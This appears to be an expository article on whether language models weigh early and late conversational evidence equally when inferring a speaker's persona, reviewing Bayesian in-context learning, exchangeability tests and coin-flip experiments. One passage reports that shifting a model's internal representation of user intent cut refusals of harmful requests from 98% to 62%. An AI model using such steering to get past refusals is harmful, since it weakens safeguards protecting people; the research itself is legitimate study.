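# Order, primacy and recency effects in language models' inference about who is speaking

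## How a language model can infer who is speaking

A large language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far. In a conversation, those probabilities depend on who is talking, because a friendly person and a hostile one would continue the same exchange differently. The model therefore has to estimate the speaker's character, using only the earlier lines. An order effect is a change in that estimate when the same lines appear in a different sequence. It is called a primacy effect when early lines get more weight and a recency effect when late lines do. A chatbot's behaviour can also move gradually away from the character it began with, which researchers call persona drift, and one possible cause is that the model gives too little weight to the instructions at the top of the conversation.

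### From next-word prediction to an assistant

As Andreas (2022) explains in *Language Models as Agent Models*, a language model is formally just a conditional distribution, $p(x_i \mid x_1 \cdots x_{i-1})$, which gives the probability of the next token $x_i$ (a word or a piece of one) given all the tokens before it, called the context. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the model again, so the model's earlier output becomes part of its input.

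*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the two stages in which developers build a chatbot from such a model. In pre-training, the model learns to predict books, news articles, code and forum threads. This produces a base model, which continues any document in whatever voice the document suggests. In post-training, developers adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, on dialogues between a user and an assistant until the assistant replies the way they want. Each turn in a dialogue is labelled with its speaker, and the model writes the assistant's turns. A system prompt, which contains instructions on how the model should behave, usually comes before the first turn.

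A context can also contain demonstrations, which are examples of how a task is done or how a speaker behaves. Marks and colleagues mention a prompt of fourteen earlier conversations, all with a helpful assistant in them, that turns a base model into a rudimentary assistant without changing its weights. This kind of change, in which the context alone alters the model's predictions, is called in-context learning.

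### Why predicting text rewards inferring its author

Suppose a document has just asserted that rutabagas are sentient and is about to give the best evidence for it. Few writers believe this, but this one does, so a model that predicts the next words from the average writer's views about rutabagas will predict badly. It does better if it infers what else such an author probably believes.

Andreas also built a toy version of his example, an encyclopedia written by equal numbers of three types of author: A-types believe one set of propositions, B-types believe another, and O-types believe everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article is an unsigned list of ten propositions by a single author. Andreas trained a small neural network to predict the next token on 10,000 of these articles, then used it to generate new ones. Of the generated articles, 31% fitted an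 A-type author, 33% fitted a B-type, and the rest fitted only an O-type. Most individual articles had a recognisable author, even though the network's output as a whole did not fit one coherent set of beliefs. A simple classifier could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state partway through an article. When Andreas set the initial state to the average for A-type articles, 89% of the output was A-type.

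Real authors do not recite lists of facts, and Andreas grants that real models infer authors less cleanly than this; otherwise, the models of 2022 would not have contradicted themselves within a paragraph. Andreas also remarks that a model starts generating text with no commitment to any particular author. Each word it samples narrows down who the author could be, and later words have to stay consistent with that.

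### The persona as a hidden variable

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave this idea a mathematical form. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits them as the first to read in-context learning as Bayesian inference. In their model of pre-training, every document has a hidden concept $\theta$ that governs how its words follow one another. The reader sees the words and never the concept. The best possible prediction then averages over the concepts, each weighted by how probable the context makes it:

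$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_\theta p(\text{output} \mid \theta, \text{context})\; p(\theta \mid \text{context})$$

The paper uses an integral, which becomes a sum when there are finitely many concepts. Its running example is a context that says Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 assigns the highest probability to "Polish". On the Bayesian account, the first two statements raise the probability of one concept, a biography that moves from name to nationality, and the model uses that concept to predict the next word.

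They proved that with enough examples such a predictor settles on the right concept, provided that it has fitted its training data exactly, the right concept is among those in that data, and each example carries more information about the concept than the unnatural joins between examples destroy.

Replacing "concept" with "persona" in the formula makes it describe inference about a speaker. Here and below, a persona is the character, with its traits and manner, that a model attributes to a speaker or voices itself. The substitution is natural, but the proof does not carry over to personas. According to *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026), the theorem does not show that arbitrary prompts in natural language trigger Bayesian inference. The Bayesian reading is still common. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) cites four papers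 in favour of it and one against, by Falck and colleagues (2024).

Order also mattered a good deal in the original experiments, even though their data were designed for Bayesian inference. Xie and colleagues trained small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) on synthetic documents that matched their theory, then gave one of them the same four examples in all 24 possible orders. Accuracy differed by 10–40% between orders. It is unclear how much of this spread an exact Bayesian predictor would also show, since the joins between examples make them depend on one another.

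### Whose character?

"Inferring the speaker" can mean estimating what a third person is like from a description, what the model's user is like, or what the character the model itself is voicing is like. People often cite experiments on one of these as evidence about another.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines a user model as the set of inferences a model makes about the user during their interaction. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) stress that these inferences may be wrong about the actual user, and that the goal is to measure whom the model believes it is talking to. "Belief" in this literature means a probability that can be extracted from the model, and does not imply experience. In three open models, they found a sort of default user: male, European, middle-income, apolitical and well-meaning.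 The models were highly confident only about the user's good intentions.

A model's evidence about which character it is playing includes the system prompt and its own earlier replies, and post-training has already made one persona, the Assistant, much more likely than others. Marks and colleagues treat the Assistant as a character in a story that the model writes, but leave open how much of a chatbot's behaviour this explains. Researchers can test which character is active by showing the model a text and asking whether it wrote it. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports such a test under system prompts for different personas. When the persona answering had also written the text, the probability of the answer "Me" averaged 0.78.

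Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for representations of speakers' emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found one set for whoever is currently speaking and a nearly unrelated set for the other party. Neither set was specific to the user or the Assistant, and both also appeared in dialogues between "Person 1" and "Person 2". So the model distinguishes speakers by their place in the exchange and reuses the same representations for everyone. This is some reason to expect findings about users to carry over to the model's own character, though a persona is supposed to last longer than an emotion.

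### A worked example

Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in odds, the ratio of two hypotheses' probabilities. Start with the odds before any evidence. For each observation, multiply by how much more probable that observation is under one hypothesis than under the other. In logarithms the multiplication becomes addition:

$$\text{log-odds after} = \text{log-odds before} + \sum_i \log \frac{p(\text{line}_i \mid \text{Warm})}{p(\text{line}_i \mid \text{Hostile})}$$

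Suppose a speaker is equally likely to be Warm or Hostile. A Warm speaker produces a courteous line with probability 0.8 and a curt one with probability 0.2. A Hostile speaker produces them with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. A courteous line therefore doubles the odds that the speaker is Warm (0.8/0.4), and a curt line cuts them to a third (0.2/0.6). After two courteous lines and one curt line, the odds are 2 × 2 × 1/3 = 4/3, so the probability that the speaker is Warm is 4/7, or about 0.571. The natural log of the odds is 0.693 + 0.693 − 1.099 ≈ 0.288.

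The order of multiplication doesn't affect the product, so every arrangement of the three lines ends at 0.571. Only the intermediate probabilities vary. Warm's probability goes from 0.25 to 0.40 to 0.571 if the curt line comes first, and from 0.67 to 0.80 to 0.571 if it comes last. A test for order effects therefore has to compare probabilities after all the evidence is in.

A reader who counts the last line in full and the other two at half their log-odds shows a recency effect. Giving the first line full weight instead would be a primacy effect.

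| Order of lines | Exact updating | Recency | Primacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| courteous, courteous, curt | 0.571 | 0.400 | 0.620 |
| courteous, curt, courteous | 0.571 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| curt, courteous, courteous | 0.571 | 0.620 | 0.400 |

The same three lines now indicate that the speaker is probably Warm or probably Hostile, depending on where the curt line falls. With the curt line in the middle, the two biases give identical answers, so an experiment that used only this order could not distinguish them.

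The example assumes that each line's probability depends only on the persona, not on the lines before it. This makes the lines exchangeable, meaning that a sequence of them has the same probability in any order.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted an equation of this kind to real models. They filled the context with up to 128 questions about whether the model would say some statement, each answered as a particular persona (a psychopath, for instance) would answer it, and then measured how readily the model answered a new question in character. The log-odds of an in-character answer rose in proportion to $N^{1-\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of examples, so each further example added less than the one before. With another term for direct manipulation of the model's internal state, the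 fitted equation predicted held-out answers with a correlation of 0.98. This is good evidence that personas behave like hypotheses that gain support, but it does not show whether order matters. The diminishing returns in the equation depend on the number of examples, not their order, and every example matched the same persona, so there was no conflicting evidence to put first or last.

### Reading a model's belief

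The 0.571 in the example comes from a formula. To get the corresponding number from a model, an experimenter can look at answer probabilities, ask a probe question, observe behaviour or inspect internal activations. These methods do not always give the same result.

Measuring the probability of a fixed answer takes the least compute. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, took the probabilities that models gave to "heads" and "tails" as the next word and rescaled them to sum to one. Every model gave heads the higher probability before seeing any flips. Base models generally kept heads at about 60–80% even when the prompt stated a different bias for the coin. A raw answer probability therefore mixes the model's belief with a bias towards certain words. Marks and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly computed that 3 +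 5 = 8 and then answered "No" when asked to confirm it, apparently because it tends to answer "No" to simple arithmetic questions. This problem affects order experiments less than most, because a constant bias towards one word adds the same amount to the log-odds in every order and so cancels when the orders are compared.

Researchers can also put a probe question about the speaker at the end of the context. Holmov and colleagues used multiple-choice questions in at least four layouts per attribute, put each option at every letter, and averaged the results. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* instead starts the model's reply with a half-finished encyclopedia infobox about the user, which the model has to complete. Both methods force an answer, even if the model had inferred nothing about the speaker before the probe. The question also adds new text in the most recent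 position.

Behaviour is closest to what people care about. Holmov and colleagues gave a model harmful requests and changed only its internal representation of the user's intent, from adversarial towards benign. Refusals fell from 98% to 62%. The model's beliefs about the user therefore affect its behaviour, but it still refused most of the requests, so other factors must matter too. A chatbot thoroughly trained to be polite might answer Warm and Hostile users in the same tone even if it can tell them apart. Still, even trivial behaviour can be informative. Radmard (2025), in *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, could tell which persona had been active from yes-or-no answers to nonsense questions.

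Researchers could also estimate the model's belief at every line, without asking it a question, from its activations, the numbers inside the network as it reads. For a mixture of known personas, *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) averages the internal state after long runs of statements from each persona, expresses the state after a shorter run as a blend of those averages, and treats the proportions as the model's belief. More often, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts an attribute from activations. A probe's high score can be misleading. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) re-examined published probes for users' age, gender, education and social status that were right 94–98% of the time. A classifier that saw only short word sequences from the conversations scored 92–98%. Because the text itself revealed the attributes,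 the probes could neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its user. Probes can also do worse on text unlike their training data. Holmov and colleagues trained one on explicit statements about the user, and its score (on a scale where 1 is perfect) dropped from 0.99 on similar statements to 0.43 on natural conversations.

Shuffling lines leaves the vocabulary almost unchanged, so Garg's objection is weaker in order experiments. But activations can be misleading there for another reason. Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion representations are mostly local. They reflect whatever matters for the next few words, and the model can look back at earlier representations when it needs them. A probe at the end of the context could therefore show a strong recency effect even if every line has equal influence on the model's eventual answer.

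It seems wise, then, to take more than one kind of reading before believing in an order effect. In the basic experiment, a researcher gives a model the two courteous lines and the curt one, once with the curt line first and once with it last, and compares its estimates of the speaker. The questions are whether the estimate depends on the order and whether it should.

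## Exchangeability and whether models satisfy it

In the worked example, exact updating reached the same estimate in every order because the lines were exchangeable. In symbols, observations $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ are exchangeable if

$$p(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = p(x_{\sigma(1)}, \ldots, x_{\sigma(n)})$$

for every permutation $\sigma$ of their positions.

The definition can describe a speaker or a reader. A speaker with a fixed character may produce lines whose order carries no information. A language model that reads those lines has its own probabilities for them, and these may still depend on the order. (If the speaker's character changes along the way, the order is itself evidence, and a good reader should use it.)

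### Exchangeability without independence

Exchangeable observations can depend on one another, and inference about a speaker requires that they do. Before any evidence, the speaker in the example produces a courteous line with probability 0.6, halfway between Warm's 0.8 and Hostile's 0.4. After one courteous line, the speaker is Warm with probability 2/3, and the probability of another courteous line rises to 0.667. If the lines were independent, it would stay at 0.6, and a reader would learn nothing about the speaker from them. The probability of the whole sequence still doesn't depend on the order of the lines. Two courteous lines followed by a curt one have probability 0.6 × 0.667 × 0.28 = 0.112. With the curt line first, the probability is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.112.

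Once the persona is fixed, the lines are independent. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1929 that every exchangeable sequence has this structure, provided that it could go on forever. For some hidden quantity $\theta$ with a prior $\pi$, and for every length $n$,

$$p(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \int \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid \theta)\, \pi(\theta)\, d\theta$$

An exchangeable sequence looks as if someone had drawn $\theta$ once from the prior and then drawn every observation independently given $\theta$. In the example, $\theta$ is the persona and the integral is a sum over Warm and Hostile.

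Such a mixture is exchangeable because a product doesn't depend on the order of its factors. The converse is more useful here because it doesn't require finding a variable for "persona" inside a network. If the network's probabilities are exchangeable, its predictions match those of a Bayesian reader with some prior, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that the prior is sensible.

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024) build on this converse in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Can Naturally Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, and call their main observation tautological. Suppose a model has read some of a patient's answers to a questionnaire and then generates many possible sets of further answers. If the model is exchangeable, the variation between those sets is its uncertainty about the patient's mental state. The exchangeable units are whole question-and-answer pairs. The words within an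 answer aren't expected to be exchangeable, and neither are the words within a courteous line.

The proviso about going on forever matters in unusual cases. If a box holds one red and one black ball and you draw both, either order has probability 1/2, so the draws are exchangeable. But no hidden proportion of red could have produced them, because any proportion that allows both colours would sometimes give two reds.

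### The martingale property

A direct test of exchangeability compares orders, and ten lines already have more than 3.6 million of them. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a weaker condition instead, the martingale property. It requires that for all $n$ and $k$,

$$p(x_{n+1} = x \mid x_1, \ldots, x_n) = p(x_{n+k} = x \mid x_1, \ldots, x_n)$$

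Under exchangeability, a model's prediction for observation $n+1$ must equal its prediction for any later observation $n+k$, given only the first $n$ observations, because swapping the two positions leaves every probability unchanged. Equivalently, if the model fills in the missing observations from its own forecasts, its prediction should stay the same on average.

Falck and colleagues explain the point with a drug trial in which a company has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to simulate the other 50. The simulated results add no information about the drug beyond what the model already had. If the model's prediction still shifts on average after the simulation, it has used its own output as new evidence, which Falck and colleagues call an introspective hallucination.

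The Warm and Hostile example passes. After one courteous line, the probability that the next is courteous is 0.667. If it is, the probability of a courteous line after that rises to 0.72, and if it is curt, the probability falls to 0.56. The average of these two values, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 0.667 × 0.72 + 0.333 × 0.56 = 0.667, which equals the starting probability.

However, a predictor can have the martingale property without being exchangeable. Consider a rule for predicting a coin, with heads as 1 and tails as 0: the new prediction is half the old prediction plus half the last outcome, starting at 0.5. If the current prediction is $p$, the next outcome is heads with probability $p$, so the expected new prediction is $p/2 + p/2 = p$. The rule is a martingale at every step. Compare it with Laplace's rule, which is exact Bayesian updating when every bias of the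 coin is equally likely beforehand, on two heads and a tail:

| Order | Laplace: probability of sequence | Laplace: next prediction | Half-and-half: probability of sequence | Half-and-half: next prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.083 | 0.60 | 0.047 | 0.44 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.083 | 0.60 | 0.047 | 0.69 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.083 | 0.60 | 0.078 | 0.81 |

The half-and-half rule gives the last outcome half of the total weight, the one before it a quarter, and the one before that an eighth. It can therefore predict tails or strongly predict heads from the same three flips, depending on their order. This is a pure recency effect, and a test of the martingale property does not detect it.

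Laplace's rule also mixes the old prediction with the last outcome, but the weight on the outcome is 1/3 for the first flip, 1/4 for the second, 1/5 for the third and so on. Shrinking the weights this way makes all the flips count equally in the end. The martingale property holds for any schedule of weights, shrinking or not, because it constrains only where the prediction goes on average.

### What the martingale tests found

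Falck and colleagues gave a model $n$ observations, had it generate $m$ more, and repeated this many times to get a set of sample paths. From the paths they computed statistics based on two consequences of the martingale property. Given the observed data,

$$E[g(x_{n+1})] = E[g(x_{n+k})] \quad\text{and}\quad E[(x_{j+k+1} - x_{j+1})\,x_j] = 0$$

where $g$ is a function such as the value itself or its square, and $j$ is a position on the generated path. The left-hand equation fails if the generated values drift. The right-hand one fails if an outcome predicts which way later values will move. They also measured how much the paths disagree with one another about the hidden quantity, using the interquartile range of the estimates from each path. This spread should shrink as $n$ grows, at the rate familiar from statistics, with the squared error proportional to $1/n$. In the martingale checks,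 a model failed if its statistic lay outside the range that a reference Bayesian predictor produced through the same sampling procedure.

The half-and-half rule would satisfy both equations. The spread should still reveal it, because uncertainty about the coin would not shrink under this rule as the number of flips grew.

The three tasks were deliberately simple. The first used flips of a biased coin, and the second used numbers drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean. The third described patients in words as having or lacking a symptom and a disease, where the disease had probability 0.7 with the symptom and 0.3 without it. The models were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now several generations old.

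| Task | Observed | Generated | Result of the martingale checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin with heads at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 | 50 | 25 | Mostly passed; GPT-4 was the main exception, at 0.3 and 0.5 |
| The same coins | 50 | 100 | More frequent failures |
| Bell curve with mean −1 | 100 | 50 | Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed |
| Symptom and disease | 80 | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models reported, both deviated |

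GPT-3.5 also failed on the bell curve under other settings. On the coin, the larger GPT-3 did better than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4. Falck and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning, the post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, caused this reversal. The spread shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, but shrank at close to the Bayesian rate in the larger GPT-3 and Mistral.

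Falck and colleagues concluded that they had falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. That seems right for exact Bayesian inference, but it is less clear for approximate inference. The failures on long paths are the weakest part of the evidence. Falck and colleagues acknowledge that if a model has a small chance of going wrong at each step, the chance of at least one error grows quickly with the length of the path. At 1% per step, it is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. A model could therefore update well on what it reads and still fail because it occasionally writes something strange. The failures on the bell curve and the symptom task are harder to explain this way, since those paths were only half as long as the data.

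Models' updating also gets worse over longer sequences when the observations come from outside the model. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) correlates the changes in models' beliefs during games with the changes that Bayes' rule prescribes. In early rounds the agreement was reasonable, and better for beliefs extracted from the models' internals than for stated beliefs, but it deteriorated as the games went on.

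*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) measures drift directly in the models' predicted probabilities instead of estimating it from generated values. It reports that the violations are concentrated early on the path, and that fine-tuning a model to be consistent with its own later predictions greatly reduces them. This is useful for anyone who simulates patients, but it doesn't show that the tuned models treat early and late evidence alike, because the half-and-half rule treats them differently and has no drift. The 2024 tests didn't shuffle the observations, so they don't measure the size of any order effect either.

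### Forgetting in coin flips

Gupta and colleagues came closer to measuring recency. They showed models 100 coin flips, of which the first 50 came from a coin with 75% heads and the last 50 from one with 25%, and read off the predicted probability of heads along the way. To these curves they fitted a Bayesian update with forgetting. It keeps a tally $\alpha$ for heads and $\beta$ for tails, and shrinks both by a factor $\gamma$ before adding each new flip:

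$$\alpha \leftarrow \gamma\alpha + [\text{heads}], \qquad \beta \leftarrow \gamma\beta + [\text{tails}], \qquad \text{prediction} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

The brackets equal 1 if the flip came up that way and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma = 1$, every flip counts equally, which is exact updating. With a smaller $\gamma$, a flip from $j$ steps ago counts $\gamma^j$ as much as the latest one, and all the flips together weigh about as much as $1/(1-\gamma)$ fresh ones. The table gives that figure in brackets.

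| Model | Best-fit $\gamma$, base | Best-fit $\gamma$, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 (8 flips) | 0.47 (2 flips) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 (3 flips) | 0.91 (11 flips) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 (2 flips) | 0.31 (1.4 flips) |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 (8 flips) | – |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 0.33 (1.5 flips) | – |

Once the tallies have settled, $\gamma = 0.5$ is the half-and-half rule used in the counterexample. That rule is close to the best fit for Gemma 2 and the instruction-tuned Llama, so the counterexample is less contrived than it looks. A predictor that followed any of these fitted rules exactly would still be a martingale.

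Gupta and colleagues argue that models broadly follow Bayesian updates and that most of the error comes from the models' initial bias towards heads. As few as three example flips improved the predictions noticeably, although even 100 did not remove the error. Among Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, larger ones were no better at this than smaller ones. The amount of attention on a stretch of flips was also uncorrelated with the quality of the model's estimate.

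A $\gamma$ of 0.31 is hard to reconcile with the view that the models update correctly from a wrong starting point. But the figures may overstate the problem. The coin changed halfway, so the flips were not exchangeable, and a reader who suspected a change would be right to discount old flips. Fitting $\gamma$ to sequences from one unchanging coin would show how much forgetting remains when old flips are as informative as new ones. The effect of instruction tuning is also less consistent than the paper suggests. It lowered $\gamma$ in two of the three pairs and raised it in Mistral.

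A similar law appears in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), for messages instead of flips. Each message multiplies the existing log-odds by a factor $1 + a$ and then adds its own shift. If $a$ is zero, this is Bayes' rule, and the order of two independent messages doesn't affect the result. If $a$ is negative, the second message shrinks what the first one contributed. The values fitted to models' responses to single messages predict that a message counts for more when it comes later.

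### Bayesian on average over orderings?

One reply to Falck and colleagues is that they held transformers to a standard these networks cannot meet. Attention, which combines information from different tokens, does not by itself track their positions. Developers therefore add position encodings, which mark each token's place in the text. Without something like them, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" could look the same to the model. In *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) argue that because these encodings break order invariance by design, a model should be judged on its average performance over random orderings of the same observations. Their 2026 revision limits the claim to material whose order is arbitrary, such as demonstrations or retrieved documents.

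Their main theorem bounds how much order can matter for coin flips. Let $\Delta_n$ be the standard deviation, over random orderings of $n$ flips, of the model's expected log score on the next flip (the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the outcome). Suppose that order affects the output only through the average position encoding of the heads, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i\, PE(i)$, and that the model's log-odds change by at most $L$ for each unit of change in this average. Then

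$$\Delta_n \le \frac{L\,\sigma_{PE}}{2\sqrt{n-1}}$$

where $\sigma_{PE}$ measures how far apart the position encodings lie. The proof is short. A random ordering deals the heads onto random positions, and the average of many random draws varies less than the average of a few.

The problem is that the theorem treats $L$ as a constant. Swapping a head with a tail changes that average by an amount proportional to $1/n$, so if $L$ is fixed, the influence of any one position has to fade as the sequence gets longer. With a predictor like the half-and-half rule, the last flip moves the prediction by half however many flips came before, so $L$ grows with $n$ and the bound gives no guarantee. The theorem therefore assumes there is no persistent recency effect, which is the kind that would matter most in a long conversation. Chlon and colleagues do say that $L$ has to be measured, and that they don't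 intend the bound to predict the size of order effects in large models.

$\Delta_n$ can also miss order dependence. For a fair coin, predictions of 0.4 and 0.6 have the same expected log score, so a model that switched between them depending on the order would have a gap of exactly zero.

A further theorem is meant to justify the word "Bayesian" in the title. It states that a trained transformer needs on average $nH(p) + O(\sqrt{n \log n})$ bits to encode $n$ flips, where $H(p)$ is the minimum average number of bits per flip for a coin with bias $p$. The proof assumes that the network keeps a running count of heads with a shrinking error, which is most of what one would want to prove. An exact Bayesian predictor's excess over $nH(p)$ grows only like $\log n$, so many non-Bayesian predictors would also satisfy the theorem's looser bound. Averaging over orderings adds nothing to this theorem,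 since independent coin flips already arrive in random order. Torrielli, in *"Bayesian in expectation" is not a theorem (yet)*, a critical review apparently written about the first version, also finds the story appealing but the formal part too weak to support it.

#### The measured gap

Chlon and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on sequences with equal numbers of heads and tails. Their headline measure is a proxy gap, the average of

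$$\left|\log p(x_n \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{n-1}) - \log p(x_n \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{n-2})\right|$$

or how much the probability of the last flip changes when the model gets to see the flip before it. It fell from 0.74 at 10 flips to 0.26 at 50, which they present as order sensitivity that decays with more context.

This measure involves no shuffling, though, and even an exact Bayesian predictor doesn't score zero on it, because each new flip should change its prediction a little. With Laplace's rule the gap is about 0.11 at 10 flips and 0.02 at 50. GPT-4o-mini's gap was about 7 times the Bayesian one at 10 flips and about 13 times at 50. Its predictions became steadier with more data, which counts against a memory as short as the half-and-half rule's. But the model got worse relative to Bayesian updating over this range, and the proxy gap doesn't support the paper's title.

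A better experiment in the same paper keeps the number of flips and the number of heads fixed and shuffles only the order. An exchangeable predictor would give the same probability for every order. The standard deviation of GPT-4o-mini's probability was about 10 percentage points after 20 flips and 5 after 200 (variances of 0.0102 and 0.0024), so ten times as much evidence roughly halved the effect of order. Placing neutral text before the flips, which shifts their positions but adds no evidence, also changed the proxy gap by up to 0.2.

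The effect also appears in tasks that don't involve coins. On small classification tasks with eight demonstrations each, reordering the demonstrations typically moved the model's probability for an answer by 13 or 19 percentage points, depending on the type of task. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) finds a similar effect when a language model estimates an unknown curve from a few measured points. The order of the points changed the language model's final state but not that of a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for the same task.

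#### One conversation has one order

Even a model that is exactly right on average over orderings may not be Bayesian in a particular conversation. In the worked example, the reader who favours the last line and the reader who favours the first both give Warm an average probability of 0.547 over the three orders, close to the correct 0.571. Both are nearly Bayesian on average, but they disagree about whether a speaker who ends on a curt line is Warm.

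Each user sees only one of these orders, so averaging over orders removes the effect that matters to them. If the curt line happens to come last, it doesn't help the user much that the model would have answered differently had the lines come in another order. Chlon and colleagues have a point that exact invariance is too strict a test for any approximate system, and a difference in the sixth decimal place doesn't matter. But that is a reason to measure how large the order effect is.

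Where order really is arbitrary, a good engineering fix is to average the model's predictions over $k$ random orderings of the same evidence. This reduces the standard deviation due to order by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$, so 16 runs cut it to a quarter. The measured slope on a logarithmic scale was −0.498 on one set of tasks and −0.499 on the other, against a theoretical −0.5. Any predictor would show this reduction, as well as an improvement in average log score like the one Chlon and colleagues report for two open models judging claims against shuffled evidence. The size of the improvement is more informative, since it was about ten times larger for one model than for the other (0.104 against 0.0098 nats per token), and order evidently affected them to very different degrees. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) also treats position dependence as a violation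 to be corrected, and encourages generation that does not depend on order so that its Bayesian analysis can apply.

A model may not be exchangeable even if its predictions ignore the order of earlier observations. Suppose a model predicts heads with probability 0.5 on the first flip, 0.9 after a head and 0.5 after a tail. With only one earlier flip, the prediction can't depend on order, yet the model gives head-then-tail probability 0.05 and tail-then-head probability 0.25. No prior over the coin's bias gives these two sequences different probabilities. So averaging a model's predictions over orderings can remove order effects without making the model Bayesian.

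### Transformers that come close to order invariance

Chlon and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on coin flips, using four different position encodings or none. After 20 flips, shuffling produced a variance of about $4 \times 10^{-16}$ in the network without encodings and between $2 \times 10^{-8}$ and $4 \times 10^{-6}$ in the others. They interpret this difference as evidence that positional information causes order sensitivity.

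The number for the network without encodings is rounding error, because that network pools its inputs in a way that discards their order. The most order-sensitive of these networks varied by only about 0.2 percentage points, against 10 for GPT-4o-mini on the same kind of test. Position encodings make an order effect possible, but a network trained on data whose order carries no information learns to ignore them almost entirely. The sensitivity of deployed models must therefore have more to do with what they learned than with the encodings themselves. This counts against the reply to Falck and colleagues, which attributes the sensitivity to the architecture.

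Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026), in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, found a similar result on a harder problem. They trained a small GPT-2 on simulated datasets, using the rotary position encodings common in current models. Before each target dataset, the network read 20 related ones, from which it could infer the appropriate prior. Shuffling the related datasets produced predictions that differed from each other by an average KL divergence of 0.0002, where zero means identical distributions. Shuffling the points within datasets gave an average of 0.0001. The predictions' divergence from the correct Bayesian prediction was also small, at 0.005, and order contributed very little to it.

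This success depended on inputs of familiar length. When Zhu and colleagues trained a network on up to 10 related datasets and tested it on 15 or 20, its divergence from the Bayesian answer rose from 0.0014 to about 0.03. They attribute the increase to inputs far longer than any in training.

*Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) gives the clearest example of how a network can weigh observations equally. They trained 45 tiny transformers, each with 4,051 parameters, on shuffled triplets of symbols in which one symbol was the hidden cause of the other two. As with courteous and curt lines, each effect adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of the cause. Two agreeing effects should therefore shift the log-odds twice as far as one, and two conflicting effects should cancel out.

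The networks did this in two steps. The attention layer approximately averaged the two observations, giving them nearly equal weight whichever came first. An average keeps the direction of the evidence but not its amount, so a later normalisation step scaled the result up when there were two observations. Swapping the observations changed the predictions by no more than the networks' ordinary error. For combinations that Mohammadpour and Franke had withheld from training, the scaling was somewhat less than double, but order still made no difference.

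Developers can also deliberately make a model more exchangeable. Ye and colleagues tried shuffling the training data, penalising order dependence, and changing the mask that controls which earlier items each item can attend to. Changing the mask worked best, and greatly improved estimates of hidden quantities with 41 times fewer parameters. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) adds a training term for order, which mainly improves consistency across presentation orders.

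All of these networks learned from artificial data that contained nothing like a conversation. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) fine-tuned ordinary language models of up to 14 billion parameters to predict people's choices in 160 psychological experiments described in plain language. To test for order effects, they shuffled a participant's earlier trials 50 times and measured how much the prediction for the current trial varied.

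In one experiment, 768 participants picked the odd one out from unrelated sets of three objects. The order of earlier sets carries no information, and reordering them barely changed the fine-tuned models' predictions. This comes closest to showing that a pretrained language model can learn order invariance in natural language. But it is only one task, and a model that ignored the earlier trials would also pass, which is a real possibility when each choice has so little to do with the last. In a control experiment on choices between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones, each offer depended on the participant's previous answer, and shuffling the trials changed the predictions, as expected.

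## When the order of evidence should matter

A Bayesian ignores the order of evidence only when the evidence is exchangeable, so sensitivity to order doesn't by itself show that a language model isn't Bayesian. Falck and colleagues could assume exchangeability because they drew their coin flips and patients at random, but the evidence in a conversation isn't guaranteed to be exchangeable. *From exchangeability to rational belief* (Costa, 2025) calls exchangeability a conditionally rational assumption, suited to an observer who has no reason to think the order is informative. Temporal order, causal dependence or context can each give an observer a reason to think it is.

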